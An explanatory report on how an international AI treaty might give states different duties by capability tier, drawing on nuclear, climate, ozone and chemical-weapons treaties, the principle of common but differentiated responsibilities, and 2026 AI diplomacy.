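# Differentiated obligations by capability tier in an AI treaty

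## How treaties give their parties different duties, and where AI stands

A treaty is an agreement between states that is binding under international law. Its parties are the states that accept it and any bodies, such as the European Union, that may join alongside them. Some treaties give every party the same duties. Many others sort the parties into classes, or tiers, and give each class different duties. Lawyers call duties that vary in this way differentiated obligations. The climate, ozone, nuclear and trade treaties all contain some.

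An AI treaty with capability tiers would sort states, or the companies and computing centres inside them, by capability, for example by how much computing power they hold or whether they are home to a company that trains the most powerful models. Those in the top tier would have the heaviest duties. No known treaty of this kind was in force in late 2026, so the evidence on how one might work comes from older treaties on other subjects and from drafts.

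### Equal states, unequal duties

A treaty can sort its parties into tiers with different duties, although this seems hard to reconcile with a basic rule of international law. Article 2(1) of the United Nations Charter makes the "sovereign equality" of its members the organisation's first principle. Nauru, with about 12,000 inhabitants, is a state in the same sense as Russia. But both are parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which Russia may keep nuclear weapons and Nauru may not acquire them.

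Unequal treaty duties are compatible with sovereign equality because states consent to them. Sovereign equality gives every state the same legal standing, including the same capacity to make treaties and the same freedom to stay out of them, but it doesn't guarantee that every state will have the same duties. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), the general rulebook for treaty-making, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. India, for example, objected to the inequality in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, never joined, and has no duties under it. A state that does accept a limit on its freedom is using its sovereignty, as the League of Nations' court held in the *Wimbledon* case of 1923.

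Legal consent is a fairly weak safeguard, though. The Vienna Convention voids treaties obtained by the unlawful threat or use of force, but it has no matching rule for economic pressure, and states remember bargains they made when they were weak. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, reports that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, attributed China's drive in AI to its "century plus of humiliation and unequal treaties". If he is right, a Chinese government would closely scrutinize any AI treaty that put China in a different tier from the United States, even if the technical reasons for doing so were good.

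The need for consent also gives a veto to the states whose participation a treaty's designer most needs. A treaty that places the heaviest duties on the strongest AI powers must still leave them better off, in their own judgement, than having no treaty.

Parties can also have unequal duties without tiers, because a state joining a treaty can often file a reservation, a declaration that it does not accept some provision. Each state writes its own reservations to suit itself, whereas the parties negotiate tiers together and write them into the treaty, so every government can see in advance what duties it and its rivals will have.

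### Five things that can differ

The most obvious way to give parties different duties is to vary **the content of the duty**. The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 created the International Labour Organization, whose conference drafts labour conventions for states to ratify. Article 405(3) required the conference to have "due regard" to countries where climate, "imperfect development of industrial organisation" or other special circumstances made industrial conditions substantially different, and to suggest modifications for them. The conference used the clause in its first convention, also of 1919, which set a general limit of eight hours a day and 48 hours a week in industry. The weekly limit was 57 hours for Japan (60 in raw silk) and 60 for British India, while China, Persia and Siam were exempt for the time being. India ratified the convention in 1921, but Japan never did, so a lighter tier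 does not guarantee that the country it was written for will join.

**The timetable** can differ while the duty stays the same. The Montreal Protocol (1987) phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Article 5 allowed developing countries with low consumption of these chemicals per head to delay compliance with the original controls by ten years. This inequality is milder than the one in the labour convention because it has an end date.

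**The conditions** on a duty can differ too. Article 4(7) of the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (1992) ties the extent to which developing countries carry out their commitments to whether developed countries deliver the money and technology they promised. A poorer party that falls short can therefore point to a richer party that has not paid. (The same convention is the best-known home of the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", on which all states share a duty but carry it unequally.)

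**Verification** means checking whether parties do what they promised. Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, which are the declarations, accounting and inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material has not gone into weapons. The article places no such obligation on the five states the treaty recognises as nuclear powers, so the parties with the most dangerous capability face the lightest inspection. The drafters of an AI treaty would presumably want the reverse, which is one reason to be careful with the nuclear analogy.

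Treaties can give parties different **shares in decisions** about later rules. In the International Monetary Fund, votes follow quotas, which roughly reflect the size of each member's economy. Most amendments to the Fund's founding treaty need 85 percent of the votes. The United States holds more than 15 percent, so it can block such an amendment by itself, while a member with a smaller share, such as Belgium, cannot.

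A single treaty can combine several of these, and negotiators can trade one against another. A state might accept closer inspection in return for more votes, or a strict final duty in return for ten more years to meet it.

### Why AI invites tiers

Most proposals for sorting AI activity start from computing power, because it is easier to measure than intelligence. A modern AI model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train it by showing it text or other data, in small pieces called tokens, and correcting the parameters after each batch. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers.

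For the usual kind of language model there is a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to produce a prediction and about four to work out the corrections. Llama 3.1 405B, which the American company Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these three numbers gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of that period, can perform about 10¹⁵ such operations per second at its peak and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. At that rate, 16,000 H100s would need about ten weeks to train the model. Training on this scale requires a building, a large power supply and chips that very few companies make, all of which an inspector can look for.

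Training compute is easy to confuse with a country's computing capacity. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, while computing capacity is the number of operations per second that the country's installed chips could perform. Legislators have mostly based duties on training compute, but comparisons between countries use computing capacity.

AI computing power is heavily concentrated in two countries. Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), compiled a dataset of large AI computing clusters and found that the United States held about 75 percent of their combined performance in March 2025 and China about 15 percent. A Federal Reserve staff note later that year put the European Union at about 5 percent. The dataset covered only a minority of the world's AI chips, Chinese owners publish less than American ones, and companies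 have built a great deal since. The figures also reflect where the clusters are located, and their owners or users may be in other countries. Still, only an enormous error would change the ranking or make the distribution close to even.

Frontier developers are even rarer. A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the most capable of their day, and Californian law sets the threshold at a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The companies that have competed for the lead have their headquarters in the United States and China. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada also train large models, but these are usually some way behind the leading ones. Google DeepMind does much of its work in London but belongs to an American company. On a strict count, only two of the 193 member states of the United Nations have frontier developers, though including countries such as France,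 Canada and the United Kingdom would raise the count to a handful.

Tiers are tempting because frontier AI development is concentrated in a few places. Most governments could easily accept a duty to report every very large training run, because they would have nothing to report. Running a national inspectorate for frontier models, however, would be expensive for most of them and serve no purpose. If the danger sits in a few places, it seems sensible to put the heavy duties there and ask the rest for something lighter, such as not hosting what the heavier tier forbids. The difficulty is that this concentration also gives those few places their bargaining power.

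### What governments had agreed by late 2026

None of the five relevant instruments or initiatives assigns different duties to different states. Only one is a treaty, and it is about human rights.

That treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its Committee of Ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024, and the signatories include the EU, the United States, Japan, Canada and Israel, according to Newsbeast's *Το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο υπερψήφισε την πρώτη διεθνή, νομικά δεσμευτική συνθήκη*. The convention is open to states outside Europe, eleven of which helped negotiate it, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*.

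Signing the convention does not make a signatory a party to it. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it (Article 30). sud.ua's *Європа вводить обов’язкові правила для державних органів щодо штучного інтелекту* reports that the European Parliament approved EU accession by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, but that the Council of the EU still had to give final approval. Neither sud.ua nor Newsbeast reports that the convention has entered into force, so it is safer to treat its entry into force as unconfirmed.

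Duties under the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI vary with the AI system in question. Newsbeast describes an obligation to take measures that suit the severity and likelihood of the harm, and this obligation is the same for Germany as for Moldova. All parties, whatever their capability, also have some freedom in how they comply. When North Macedonia signed, its justice minister, Igor Filkov, praised in particular the freedom states have to fit the measures to their own legal systems, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*.

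*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a much shorter and non-binding document published by the President of the Republic of Finland, includes the idea of a capability threshold. Leaders or foreign ministers of twenty states and the President of the European Commission endorsed it on 21 September 2026. The states were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, France and the United Kingdom were not among them.

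The signatories want companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before release, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also want UN members to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". That last phrase is the closest any of these governments came to a tier, but crossing a threshold would only trigger a meeting. The signatories left open who would measure the capability, whether it would belong to a model, a company or a state, and what anyone would have to do after the meeting. Garekar describes the declaration as a call for "binding international government oversight", which is stronger than the declaration's wording.

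Her headline on Singapore also overstates the case. Balakrishnan told the UN General Assembly on 26 September that states "must explore all options, including the idea of" a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. A framework convention sets out principles and institutions and leaves most of the hard duties to later agreements, as the 1992 climate convention did. Such a convention would be a natural place for tiers, but Balakrishnan proposed none. He argued that a durable arrangement must give every state a meaningful stake, including those without the most advanced models. He also thought it was too late to call for a halt.

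The Paris declaration of 9 November 2026 differs from the September Call in that companies signed it alongside governments. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026), citing the Canadian prime minister's office, lists the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The signatories committed to a common approach to evaluating advanced models, to accountability throughout the industry, and to sharing information and early warnings.

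Some of the promises fall on developers alone. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that developers undertook to disclose known risks and to provide ways of interrupting their models, and that the French presidency gave no timetable and no sanctions. The declaration therefore distinguishes between developers and governments as signatories, but not among governments. According to cash.ch's *KI-Risiken*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the prime ministers of Britain and Japan took part in the meeting. None of their countries is among the six in Sabah's list. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed afterwards that states might take different approaches to monitoring models, which would be a kind of differentiation that each state chose for itself.

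The United States and China, which any top tier would have to include, have dealt with each other separately. Their officials held a first dialogue on AI in September 2026 during a round of trade talks, China's commerce ministry told reporters, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Both undertakings apply equally to both governments. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while Beijing called them the "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026).

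The US and China put little in writing in November. Bessent said on the 10th that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on the 19th, President Trump told NBC that both men favoured "at least minimum guardrails", but added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

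Bessent gave a more definite account the next day, saying the two sides had agreed that neither should launch a major military operation without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That would place a real and equal duty on both countries. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included it, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

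udn's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the US and Chinese governments had confirmed a session of their formal AI dialogue for 27 November. In December, Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, relaying the South China Morning Post, still called the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel unclear, so there is no good basis for crediting the session with any result. Gong Ke, a Chinese expert quoted in the same article, wanted the two sides to begin by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report. A treaty with capability tiers would need several definitions of that kind. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

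Meanwhile, the United States treats China differently through its own law. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The best Nvidia chip that Chinese buyers could still get under licence was the H200, which Bessent called second-tier. The United States can impose export controls without China's consent, but China promises nothing in return. Bessent said that China was ordering few H200s while it tried to build its own chips.

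## Common but differentiated responsibilities as an argument for AI

Unlike export controls, treaty tiers need the consent of the states in them, so the strongest states need a reason to accept heavier obligations than the others. The best-known reason in treaty-making is the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR), which comes from environmental law.

### The wording of 1992 and 2015

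States first set out the principle in the Rio Declaration, a non-binding text adopted at a 1992 UN conference on environment and development. Under Principle 7, states "have common but differentiated responsibilities" because they have contributed differently to environmental damage. Developed countries acknowledge a responsibility of their own, both because their societies put pressure on the environment and because they have the technology and money to repair the damage.

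The United States accepted that developed countries should lead because they are able to, but not that they owe anything for the past. It joined the consensus at Rio and recorded its own interpretation, under which Principle 7 describes a "special leadership role" for developed countries based on their wealth, experience and expertise. It rejected any reading that implied American obligations or liabilities, or that reduced the responsibilities of developing countries. This was an interpretative statement and not strictly a reservation, since the declaration was not a treaty.

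The UN climate convention, also adopted in 1992, is binding. Under Article 3(1), parties should protect the climate on the basis of equity and of their "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities", and developed countries should accordingly take the lead. Rajamani (2026), in *Untangling the Gordian knot*, notes that this article, unlike Principle 7, does not mention developed countries' larger contribution to the damage. She attributes this to negotiators taking more care over a binding text. American negotiators also proposed amendments to make the article guiding rather than prescriptive, and to confine it to the convention so that nobody could later claim it had become general law.

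The Paris Agreement of 2015 repeats the principle and adds the words "in the light of different national circumstances". The phrase entered the climate talks in December 2014, shortly after a joint statement by the United States and China. As Rajamani explains, China and India could argue that the phrase changed nothing, while the United States could argue that the division into developed and developing countries would now change as circumstances did. The Paris Agreement doesn't list the countries in either group, so both readings remained possible. An AI treaty would need the same two governments to agree on a similar phrase. The precedent suggests that they could, if the drafters left undefined the part that was hardest to agree on.

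### What the International Court of Justice decided

On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, gave an advisory opinion on what states must do about climate change. Advisory opinions are authoritative but not binding in themselves. The court held that CBDR "does not establish new obligations". It helps lawyers interpret treaties and work out the rules of customary environmental law, the unwritten law that arises when states consistently act in a certain way because they think the law requires it. A state therefore cannot breach CBDR alone, only some other duty that a court will interpret in light of CBDR.

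Rajamani, who was external counsel for Vanuatu in the case, finds the judges "tantalizingly vague" about whether the principle has any legal status of its own. Judge Xue of China wrote separately that it applies directly as law, but Rajamani says Xue gave no compelling reasons.

The judges were clearer about the principle's content, saying that burdens should reflect states' historical and current contributions to emissions and their present capabilities and circumstances. This went further than the treaty texts, whose negotiators had avoided tying responsibility to past emissions.

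The International Court of Justice also held that a state's status as developed or developing "is not static" and depends on its current circumstances. A state is legally expected to take more care as its economy and capacity grow. Foster concludes in *Principles of International Environmental Law, including CBDR* that countries now sit on a spectrum rather than in two groups, and gives China as the most obvious example of a country whose obligations could increase, although the judges did not name it. Judge Xue objected that the treaties provide no basis for a middle category, which by her count holds 110 countries.

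The opinion does not set out a procedure for changing a country's status. Argentina had told the court that the lists drawn up under the 1992 convention still applied, while South Africa thought that more countries might come to identify themselves as developed. Badanova (2025) asks which of these approaches is now right, or whether a country's status changes automatically with its circumstances, and concludes that political bodies will have to decide.

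The opinion is about the environment and does not make CBDR part of the law on AI. The parties to an AI treaty would have to adopt the principle by agreement. However, to show that the required diligence varies between states, the International Court of Justice relied on its 2007 judgment on the Bosnian genocide, in which the duty to prevent genocide depended partly on a state's capacity to influence events. The idea that stronger states must do more to prevent harm therefore has support outside environmental law.

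The opinion offers no comparable support for the idea that past contributors must do more. Rajamani notes that even for climate, the judges did not explain how contributions affect the customary duty to prevent harm. A lawyer applying CBDR to AI would do better to rely on capacity. Kriebitz, Corrigan and colleagues (2025) already use CBDR in roughly this way in *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI*, as a leading example of international law that ties duties to the parties' capacity.

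### The argument restated for AI

Transferred to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. Advanced AI poses a risk that is common to all states.
2. States contribute to that risk unequally.
3. States are unequally able to reduce it.
4. So the more capable states owe more.

The premises are factual and the conclusion is about what states owe, so the argument also needs a moral premise. It could be that people should deal with risks they create, or that burdens should fall on those who can most easily carry them. Both are plausible, since a driver who causes a crash should pay for the damage, and a strong swimmer should try to save a drowning child even if she did not push the child in. But the two principles can lead to different tiers when the states that cause a problem are not the states best able to fix it.

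### How common the risk is

A tonne of carbon dioxide warms everyone's climate wherever it is emitted, and the International Court of Justice could treat the danger as "indisputably established". AI is a harder case because many of its harms stay within one country. A biased system that a Dutch agency uses to detect welfare fraud does not endanger Peru. Other harms can spread because software crosses borders easily, and a model trained in California could help someone attack a hospital in Kenya. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) argues on grounds like these that no nation can remain unaffected.

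The most serious harms from AI would affect everyone, but nobody knows how likely they are. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) accept that there is no scientific consensus on the probability that AI causes human extinction, but argue that states have a legal duty to reduce the risk anyway. They base this duty on the right to life and the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full certainty does not justify delaying measures against serious or irreversible harm. If they are right, every state already shares a common duty, and the only open question is how to divide it.

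Druzin and colleagues make a bold legal claim when they treat precaution as a general principle of international law, whereas the International Court of Justice listed it, next to CBDR, among the principles that guide the interpretation of other rules. But treaty drafters can use the argument even if this claim about existing law is wrong. States buy insurance against events whose odds they dispute, and they could likewise agree to guard against a catastrophe that would cross borders. This reasoning leads to a narrower treaty, because CBDR would then support tiers for controlling very dangerous models but not for regulating hiring software.

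### Contributions that lie mostly ahead

Contributions to AI are unequal. Two civil-society networks claim in CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026) that companies from the United States and China control over 90 percent of the world's AI data-centre capacity, which is fairly close to the shares that Pilz and colleagues found. Use is even more lopsided on one measure. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) cites a RAND analysis in which American models received about 93 percent of visits to the major language-model websites in August 2025, and Chinese models about 6 percent. However, website visits are a poor guide to danger, and they exclude models that people download and run themselves.

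The climate argument, however, draws much of its force from history. Rajamani, citing the court's opinion, reports that developed countries emitted 57 percent of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019, while the least developed countries emitted 0.4 percent. Much of that gas is still in the atmosphere and still doing harm, but old AI training runs mostly don't have lasting effects of this kind. The training of GPT-3 in 2020 adds almost nothing to the danger today, and the systems that worry people most have not been built yet. A developing country can, at least in principle, claim compensation from Britain for the coal it burned in 1900, but it is hard to see what a similar claim for AI would cover.

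The best reply is that responsibility for a risk begins before the harm does. A company that stores explosives beside a town has to take precautions from the day it opens, even if it has never had an accident, because it is the one creating the danger. Current contributions also count under the 2025 opinion. An AI version of CBDR could therefore look at who is training frontier models now and who holds the chips. (There is a small historical stock as well. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, nobody can recall the copies.)

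This reply succeeds, but it changes the principle. Dropping historical responsibility would remove the part of CBDR that the United States has resisted since 1992, along with the claim to compensation, which is a large part of the principle's appeal to poorer countries. A tier based on current activity could also go out of date within a year or two, while the 1992 climate lists stayed roughly accurate for longer.

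### When the contributors are also the capable

In climate politics, a country's contribution to the problem often doesn't match its capacity to address it. India emits a great deal but is still fairly poor, while Luxembourg is rich and emits little in total. Negotiators can argue at length about whether contribution or capacity should count for more.

In AI, contribution to the risk and capacity to address it largely coincide. The chips, engineers and companies that make a country a source of risk are also what it needs to test models, find their faults and restrain them. Citing both grounds is useful even though a simple rule that frontier states owe more would assign much the same obligations. A government that accepts only the argument from capacity, as the United States did at Rio, can then sign the same text as a government that cares about contribution.

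A country's contribution to AI risk does not always match its capacity to reduce that risk. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes the lithography machines that every producer of advanced chips relies on, so the Dutch government could do a lot to slow a dangerous project even though hardly any frontier training takes place on its territory. A small state, by contrast, might lease land and electricity to a foreign data-centre operator without employing anyone who could inspect what runs there. CBDR gives no clear answer for such a state, because the state's large contribution would justify heavy duties while its limited capacity would justify light ones.

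The word "capable" can also mislead, because in climate law it refers to the means of reducing harm, mainly money and technology, while in discussions of AI it usually refers to what a model can do or how powerful a country's AI industry is. A country could be highly capable in the AI sense and still not know how to keep its most advanced systems under control. The argument can still rely on the narrower premise that the United States and China can reduce the risk more than other countries can, if only by stopping frontier development. Stopping doesn't require great wealth, but the leaders would lose far more than a country with no frontier developer, because they would give up commercial and military advantages. A state may therefore admit that it can do more but deny that it can do so easily.

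### When the lighter tier could host the danger

The objection to the conclusion itself is the most serious one. Climate damage depends on the sum of everyone's emissions. If a poor country emits an extra million tonnes because its duties are light, a rich country can cancel this out by cutting a million more. Some AI risks have no such arithmetic, because a single uncontrolled system might be enough for a disaster. If each state has some chance of being the source, and the chances are independent, then

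chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

where p₁ is the chance that the first state is a source, and so on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two top-tier states each have a 1 percent chance and that one lower-tier state, which hosts similar work under lax rules, has a 10 percent chance. The total is about 11.8 percent. Halving the risk in both top-tier states lowers it only to 10.9 percent. Holding the lower-tier state to the standard of the other two lowers it to 3 percent. Most states could not host frontier training today, so their chance is close to zero whatever their duties are. But a lenient tier would give developers a reason to build there.

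Defenders of differentiation can reply that CBDR has never required exemptions. The International Court of Justice has said that limited means cannot justify undue delay or a general exemption from the duty of diligence. Rajamani reports that two of its judges, Bhandari and Cleveland, warned in a joint declaration that the principle is no "get-out-of-jail card". An AI treaty could apply the same core prohibition to every party, for instance on hosting a very large training run without inspection, and differentiate all other obligations. The top tier would pay for the inspectorate, report in more detail and admit inspectors more often. A country with no large data centres could comply with the prohibition at almost no expense.

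The prohibition also burdens countries that hope to have a frontier industry one day, because they would give up a freedom that the current leaders had. The argument's conclusion should therefore be weaker than the usual slogan: all states owe the same minimum, more capable states owe more than that, and latecomers may have a claim to something in return.

### Two directions of differentiation

So far, "differentiated" has meant that stronger states take on more obligations, but it can also mean that they are allowed to do more. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five recognised nuclear powers keep nuclear weapons, which all other parties must renounce. Both kinds of arrangement respond to a grave common danger over which a few states have exceptional power, but the first places the heavier burden on those states and the second places it on the rest.

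If an AI treaty followed the climate model, the United States and China would accept limits and inspections that do not apply to Chile. If it followed the nuclear model, American and Chinese developers would continue at the frontier while Chile promised never to join them. The wording of a treaty may not reveal which model it follows. For example, a rule that nobody may train above a certain threshold without a licence works like the nuclear bargain if only the existing leaders can get a licence, even though the rule looks neutral. To tell the difference, negotiators can check whether each duty restrains the leaders' own dangerous work or only that of newcomers.

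A respectable argument for the nuclear direction is that fewer developers may be safer, and the existing ones are unlikely to agree to close. On the formula above, two developers with a 1 percent chance each produce a total risk of about 2 percent, and a third raises it to about 3. This argument is separate from CBDR and gets no support from it. The nuclear direction would mainly benefit the holders of the dangerous capability, so other states would have good reason to suspect their motives. The suspicion would be stronger than in the nuclear case, because few countries need nuclear weapons for their economies but all of them may want advanced AI.

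One treaty can combine the two directions. The leaders might keep their frontier projects in exchange for accepting the most intrusive inspection, which would reverse the nuclear precedent on verification. *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, published in Pearls and Irritations, proposes a different mixture, combining the evolving commitments of climate diplomacy with the testing, limits and verification of nuclear control.

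### Who invokes the principle for AI

The clearest call for CBDR in AI comes from civil society. The Global Digital Justice Forum, a coalition of 45 organisations from developing countries, and the Global South Alliance, a network of 26, issued a joint statement before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. One of their five demands was that international cooperation on AI should follow CBDR. According to CADE's summary, they object that a few companies design and control the technology, capture its value and leave developing countries at a disadvantage in trade, taxation and intellectual property. They want global commitments to fund locally led AI infrastructure and models in the South.

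That is mainly a claim on resources. Neither CADE nor Lean reports that the networks used CBDR to demand heavier inspections or limits for frontier developers. They did call for a global moratorium on the sale and use of systems that threaten human rights, such as spyware and AI-driven autonomous weapons, but as reported it would not vary between countries. Their statement is evidence that the principle has supporters in AI politics. It is weaker evidence that those supporters want it for the purpose that capability tiers would serve. (There is a third use as well. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises a report that would apply an "overhauled CBDR" to the greenhouse gas emissions of AI.)

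The networks also draw their line between developed and developing countries, which is awkward for a safety treaty. China counts as a developing country under the climate convention, yet the networks name Chinese corporations, along with American ones, as the dominant powers in AI. A treaty that copied the climate line would put China, the world's second AI power, in the lighter tier. The United States would almost certainly reject it. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate agreement that bound the United States without new commitments for developing countries in the same period.

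Governments of developing countries have been more cautious than the campaigners. The Group of 77 (2026), a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that spoke together with China at the Geneva meeting, did not mention CBDR. Its delegate, from Uruguay, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and said that computing infrastructure, models and expertise remain highly concentrated. The bloc asked for capacity-building, technology transfer and "innovative voluntary financing". It also wanted full respect for "national sovereignty, national circumstances, development priorities and policy space".

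The Paris Agreement uses "national circumstances" to adjust a duty that all parties share, whereas the Group of 77 used the phrase to protect each government's freedom to choose. The group did endorse human oversight, transparency and accountability, on the understanding that support must accompany them so that all countries can put them into practice. That condition resembles the link between money and duties in the climate convention. But a commitment to voluntary finance and policy space falls short of a common responsibility, and the bloc cannot be counted as a supporter of capability tiers.

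China joined that statement, but its own Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 says that all countries, whatever their size or strength, should have equal rights to develop and use AI. That fits badly with the nuclear direction of differentiation, and it leaves open whether China would accept extra duties for itself. The report from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, treats the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, as a blueprint for assessing the risks of AI. Borrowing that method does not commit anyone to unequal duties. Contributors came from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and several Chinese state bodies, but a Cambridge researcher, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, co-led the project, and it is an expert report with no official standing.

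The United States has no known official position on CBDR for AI. Lean describes US policy, as set out in the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, as deregulation to preserve American dominance, which leaves little room for accepting the heaviest duties in a treaty. The record from Rio is slightly more encouraging, since in 1992 the United States was willing to say that its wealth and expertise gave it a special role, as long as nobody described that role as a debt. A text that based the extra duties on present capability and put China in the same tier would at least avoid the two things American negotiators have most consistently rejected. China would then have to give up, for AI, the developing-country status it has defended in the climate talks, and it would presumably want something in return.

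## Duties attached to activities instead of states

A treaty could avoid the dispute over China's status by classifying activities instead of countries. Every party would accept the same rule, but it would burden only the few countries where the activity takes place.

Suppose a treaty puts the United States in a heavy tier and Malaysia in a light one. A Californian hospital with 20 AI chips then has heavy duties, while a Malaysian data centre with 50,000 has light ones. If duties depend on the number of chips instead, the data centre has the heavy duties and the hospital has the light ones. Such a rule also needs less updating. As Malaysia's industry grows, each new data centre takes on the heavy duties as soon as it passes the threshold, and no conference has to vote on moving Malaysia to another tier.

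Sorting activities instead of states into tiers also removes much of the concern that dangerous work would move to states in a lenient tier, because no party to the treaty is in one. The work could still move to states outside the treaty.

### Chemicals sorted by danger

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, works largely this way. Article I bans chemical weapons for all 193 parties, and no group of states may keep them the way the five nuclear powers keep nuclear weapons. But the ban required far more of some parties than others, because each had to destroy whatever stockpile it had. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents and Albania declared 16.

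Civilian industry was harder to deal with, because many chemicals that can become weapons also have ordinary uses. The negotiators sorted these chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals with almost no use except as weapons, such as sarin. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which manufacturers use in inks and dyes and which is one step away from mustard gas. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a weapon of the First World War that is now a raw material for plastics. The more dangerous the schedule, the smaller the yearly amount that triggers a duty:

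| | Declaration above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 grams for research and medical laboratories, any amount for other permitted purposes | every declared site |
| Schedule 2 | 1 kilogram to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kilograms to 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

A party without a chemical industry has little to declare, though it must still pass a law against chemical weapons and set up an office to deal with the inspectors. One limit applies equally to every state as a whole, so the United States and Malta may each hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals for permitted purposes.

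Another limit looks just as even-handed but favours large industries. It caps the inspections that a party can receive each year at its Schedule 3 plants and at other large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals:

maximum inspections = 3 + 5 percent of the party's declared sites, but never more than 20

A country with 40 sites can receive five inspections, or one for every eight sites. A country with 340 sites reaches the ceiling of 20, or one for every 17. A country with 3,400 sites can still receive only 20, or one for every 170. If an AI treaty copied this formula for data centres, any one data centre would be least likely to be inspected in the countries that have the most.

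The convention does sort states when it allocates seats on its Executive Council, whose 41 members the parties elect by region. As a rule, 16 seats go to the parties with the most significant chemical industries in their regions: five in the group of Western Europe and other states, four in Asia, three in Africa, three in Latin America and the Caribbean, and one in Eastern Europe. This is fairly well justified, because these countries receive many of the inspections and their companies have the most secrets to lose.

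The extra power is modest. Each member has one vote, and substantive decisions need 28 votes, two thirds of the whole council. The 16 industrial members could block a decision by voting together, but none could alone. They have even less power over challenge inspections, in which one party demands a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council, or 31 members, vote within 12 hours to stop it. But no party used this procedure in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how it would work against a powerful state.

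The schedules can also go out of date. In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent, a type that Schedule 1 did not list. In November 2019 the parties agreed to add the Novichok agents, the first change to the schedules since the convention began. The change took effect in June 2020, over two years after the attack, and a delay that long would matter much more in AI.

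### The MIRI draft, threshold by threshold

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group, has made probably the most detailed attempt to write such a treaty for AI. MIRI expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose halting progress towards such systems, possibly for decades. They call their numbers best guesses and accept that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist.

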